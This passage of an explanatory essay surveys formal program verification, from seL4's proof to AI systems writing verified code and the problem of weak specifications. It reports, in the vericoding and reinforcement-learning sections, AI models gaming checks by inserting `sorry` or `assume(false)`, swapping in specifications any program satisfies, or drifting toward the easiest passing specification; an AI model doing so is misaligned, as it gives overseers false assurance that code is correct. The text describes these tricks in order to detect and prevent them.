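A much stronger requirement is a full specification of what the program should do, with a proof that the program meets it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes its proof.

| Part of seL4 | Size |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Top-level specification | 4,900 lines |
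| Proof | about 200,000 lines |

The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Testing and early use found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found another 144.

The proof establishes that the C code does only what the specification allows, assuming that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel all work correctly. Researchers later compared the compiled kernel with the C code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. The specification doesn't cover how long operations take, so the proof doesn't rule out secrets leaking through timing.

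A reviewer who wants to rely on seL4 therefore has to study its specification and assumptions. Reading the specification alone would take more than 24 hours at 200 lines an hour, and formal logic is probably slower to read than ordinary code. But the reviewer can skip the proof, which would take 1,000 hours at the same rate.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Thirty years before the seL4 paper, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that unread proofs deserve no confidence. They said that mathematicians often publish wrong proofs, and come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in other work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and tedious. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and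 gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", and they saw little reason to believe that result.

Their objection is right about human readers. Nobody is going to discuss 200,000 lines of seL4 proof, or the 17 million lines of Lean behind the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a computer can check every step, and it doesn't matter how the author found the proof. Even an unreliable AI system can write one, because the checker should reject it if any step is wrong.

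The checker can then receive the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted for proofs. In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel makes the final check that a proof is valid. Thousands of people rely on it, so experts have good reason to study it, and some have written independent checkers to compare with it. A defect in the kernel could still cause it to accept an invalid proof, but reviewers can concentrate on one program instead of each new proof.

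People who rely on a checker need to make sure that the program's producer hasn't changed what is being checked. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and in other tools a programmer can write `assume(false)`. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the tool will accept whatever comes next. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, searched AI-written proofs for such tricks and prevented models from replacing the specification with one that any program would satisfy.

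In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues fix the statement to be proved before their system starts on the proof. The final file must not contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and may use only axioms (statements accepted without proof) from an approved list.

Machine checking doesn't answer another of the 1979 objections, that a specification for real software can be as long and confusing as the software itself. The seL4 specification is more than half as long as the C code it describes. Most specifications apply to only one program, so few people will study them, unlike Lean's kernel.

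### How often AI systems succeed

Few companies would spend 20 person-years on a payroll program, so full proofs remain rare. AI systems could change this by writing the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. For most tasks, the models had five attempts, and they saw the error messages after each failure. The solutions were typically under 100 lines.

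| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in many routine proof steps, while Lean usually needs more guidance. Verus proofs must also account for overflow in Rust's fixed-size integers.

These models date from 2025, and later systems do much better on the established tests. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved 62.0% of 427 Lean tasks about programs, using a model with only eight billion parameters. In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that their system, built around Anthropic's Fable 5, had settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a Lean collection. Bursuc's models had together solved about a quarter of the VERINA tasks in Lean, but the two results aren't directly comparable because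 Ganguly and colleagues also count a task as settled when their system proves the claim false.

The same team then made harder tasks by translating Rust programs into Lean. Many of the proofs have to show that no calculation overflows and no list access goes out of range. The system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, each within 30 minutes. The highest possible score may be below 100%, because the team also generates false statements on purpose.

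These proofs are about the Lean translations of the Rust programs. The evidence that the translations match the originals comes from tests, so a reviewer who accepts such a Rust program is still relying partly on testing. Of 2,356 programming problems, 2,045 passed every stage, including a comparison of outputs from both versions.

None of these benchmarks includes a program on the scale of seL4. The longest program in *VeriContest*, one of the more demanding collections, has 334 lines, and the longest proof has 1,769.

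### What the verifier verified

A high success rate means little if the specifications are weak. This Dafny program is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and it requires only that the result not be negative. The program always returns 0, even for inputs such as 5, 3 and 7, so Dafny accepts it.

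In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system for writing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its HumanEval programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny had confirmed, for example, that these programs would finish, but not that their answers were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. The team warns that this last figure is too strict a measure of quality, since a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to the specification.

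Their own system requires a reference to the specification, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. If the tests and tools were sound, the specifications for those programs did not capture what the problems required.

People write bad specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of 161 Lean tasks with human-written specifications, and found arguable errors in 80 of them. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 13 other tasks, the English description could reasonably be read in more than one way, so a sensible specification could differ from the official one.

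Reading a specification carefully may not be enough, since programmers accepted many wrong assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. It also helps to test whether the specification rejects wrong answers. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) turned most of their postconditions into small programs and ran them on thousands of incorrect outputs. This exposed 60 postconditions that accepted at least one incorrect output.

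One of those tasks was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 twice if the number wasn't there. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8, because nobody had ruled out other negative positions. A reviewer can use the same method on a small scale by writing down a few wrong answers and checking that the specification rejects each one.

### The price of writing for a checker

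A reviewer who insists on proofs will receive fewer programs. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from an English description 97.5% of the time. Its success rate was 57.2% for specifications and 13.8% for proofs, and only 6.8% when it had to produce all three together. A correct program counts as a failure on the combined task if its proof is missing, so the low rate doesn't mean that the code got worse. With more time and better tools, agents can probably close much of the gap. On CLEVER's own measure, which also requires all three parts, the best result rose from 1 of 161 tasks to 59 in Sosso and colleagues' audit, even with the faulty specifications still in place.

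Training a model to write for a checker can also limit how much its accuracy improves. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could check. People also found the solutions easier to check, but accuracy improved only about half as much as with training for correct answers alone. The solutions were explanations in English, so the loss for programs could be larger or smaller.

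Training with a checker seems to help a great deal when the goal is a verified program. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that rewarding a model based on a verifier's verdicts and error messages raised its score on unseen DafnyBench tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. The training included a separate audit that could overrule the verifier, because rewarding a model for passing verification can push it toward the easiest specification that passes.
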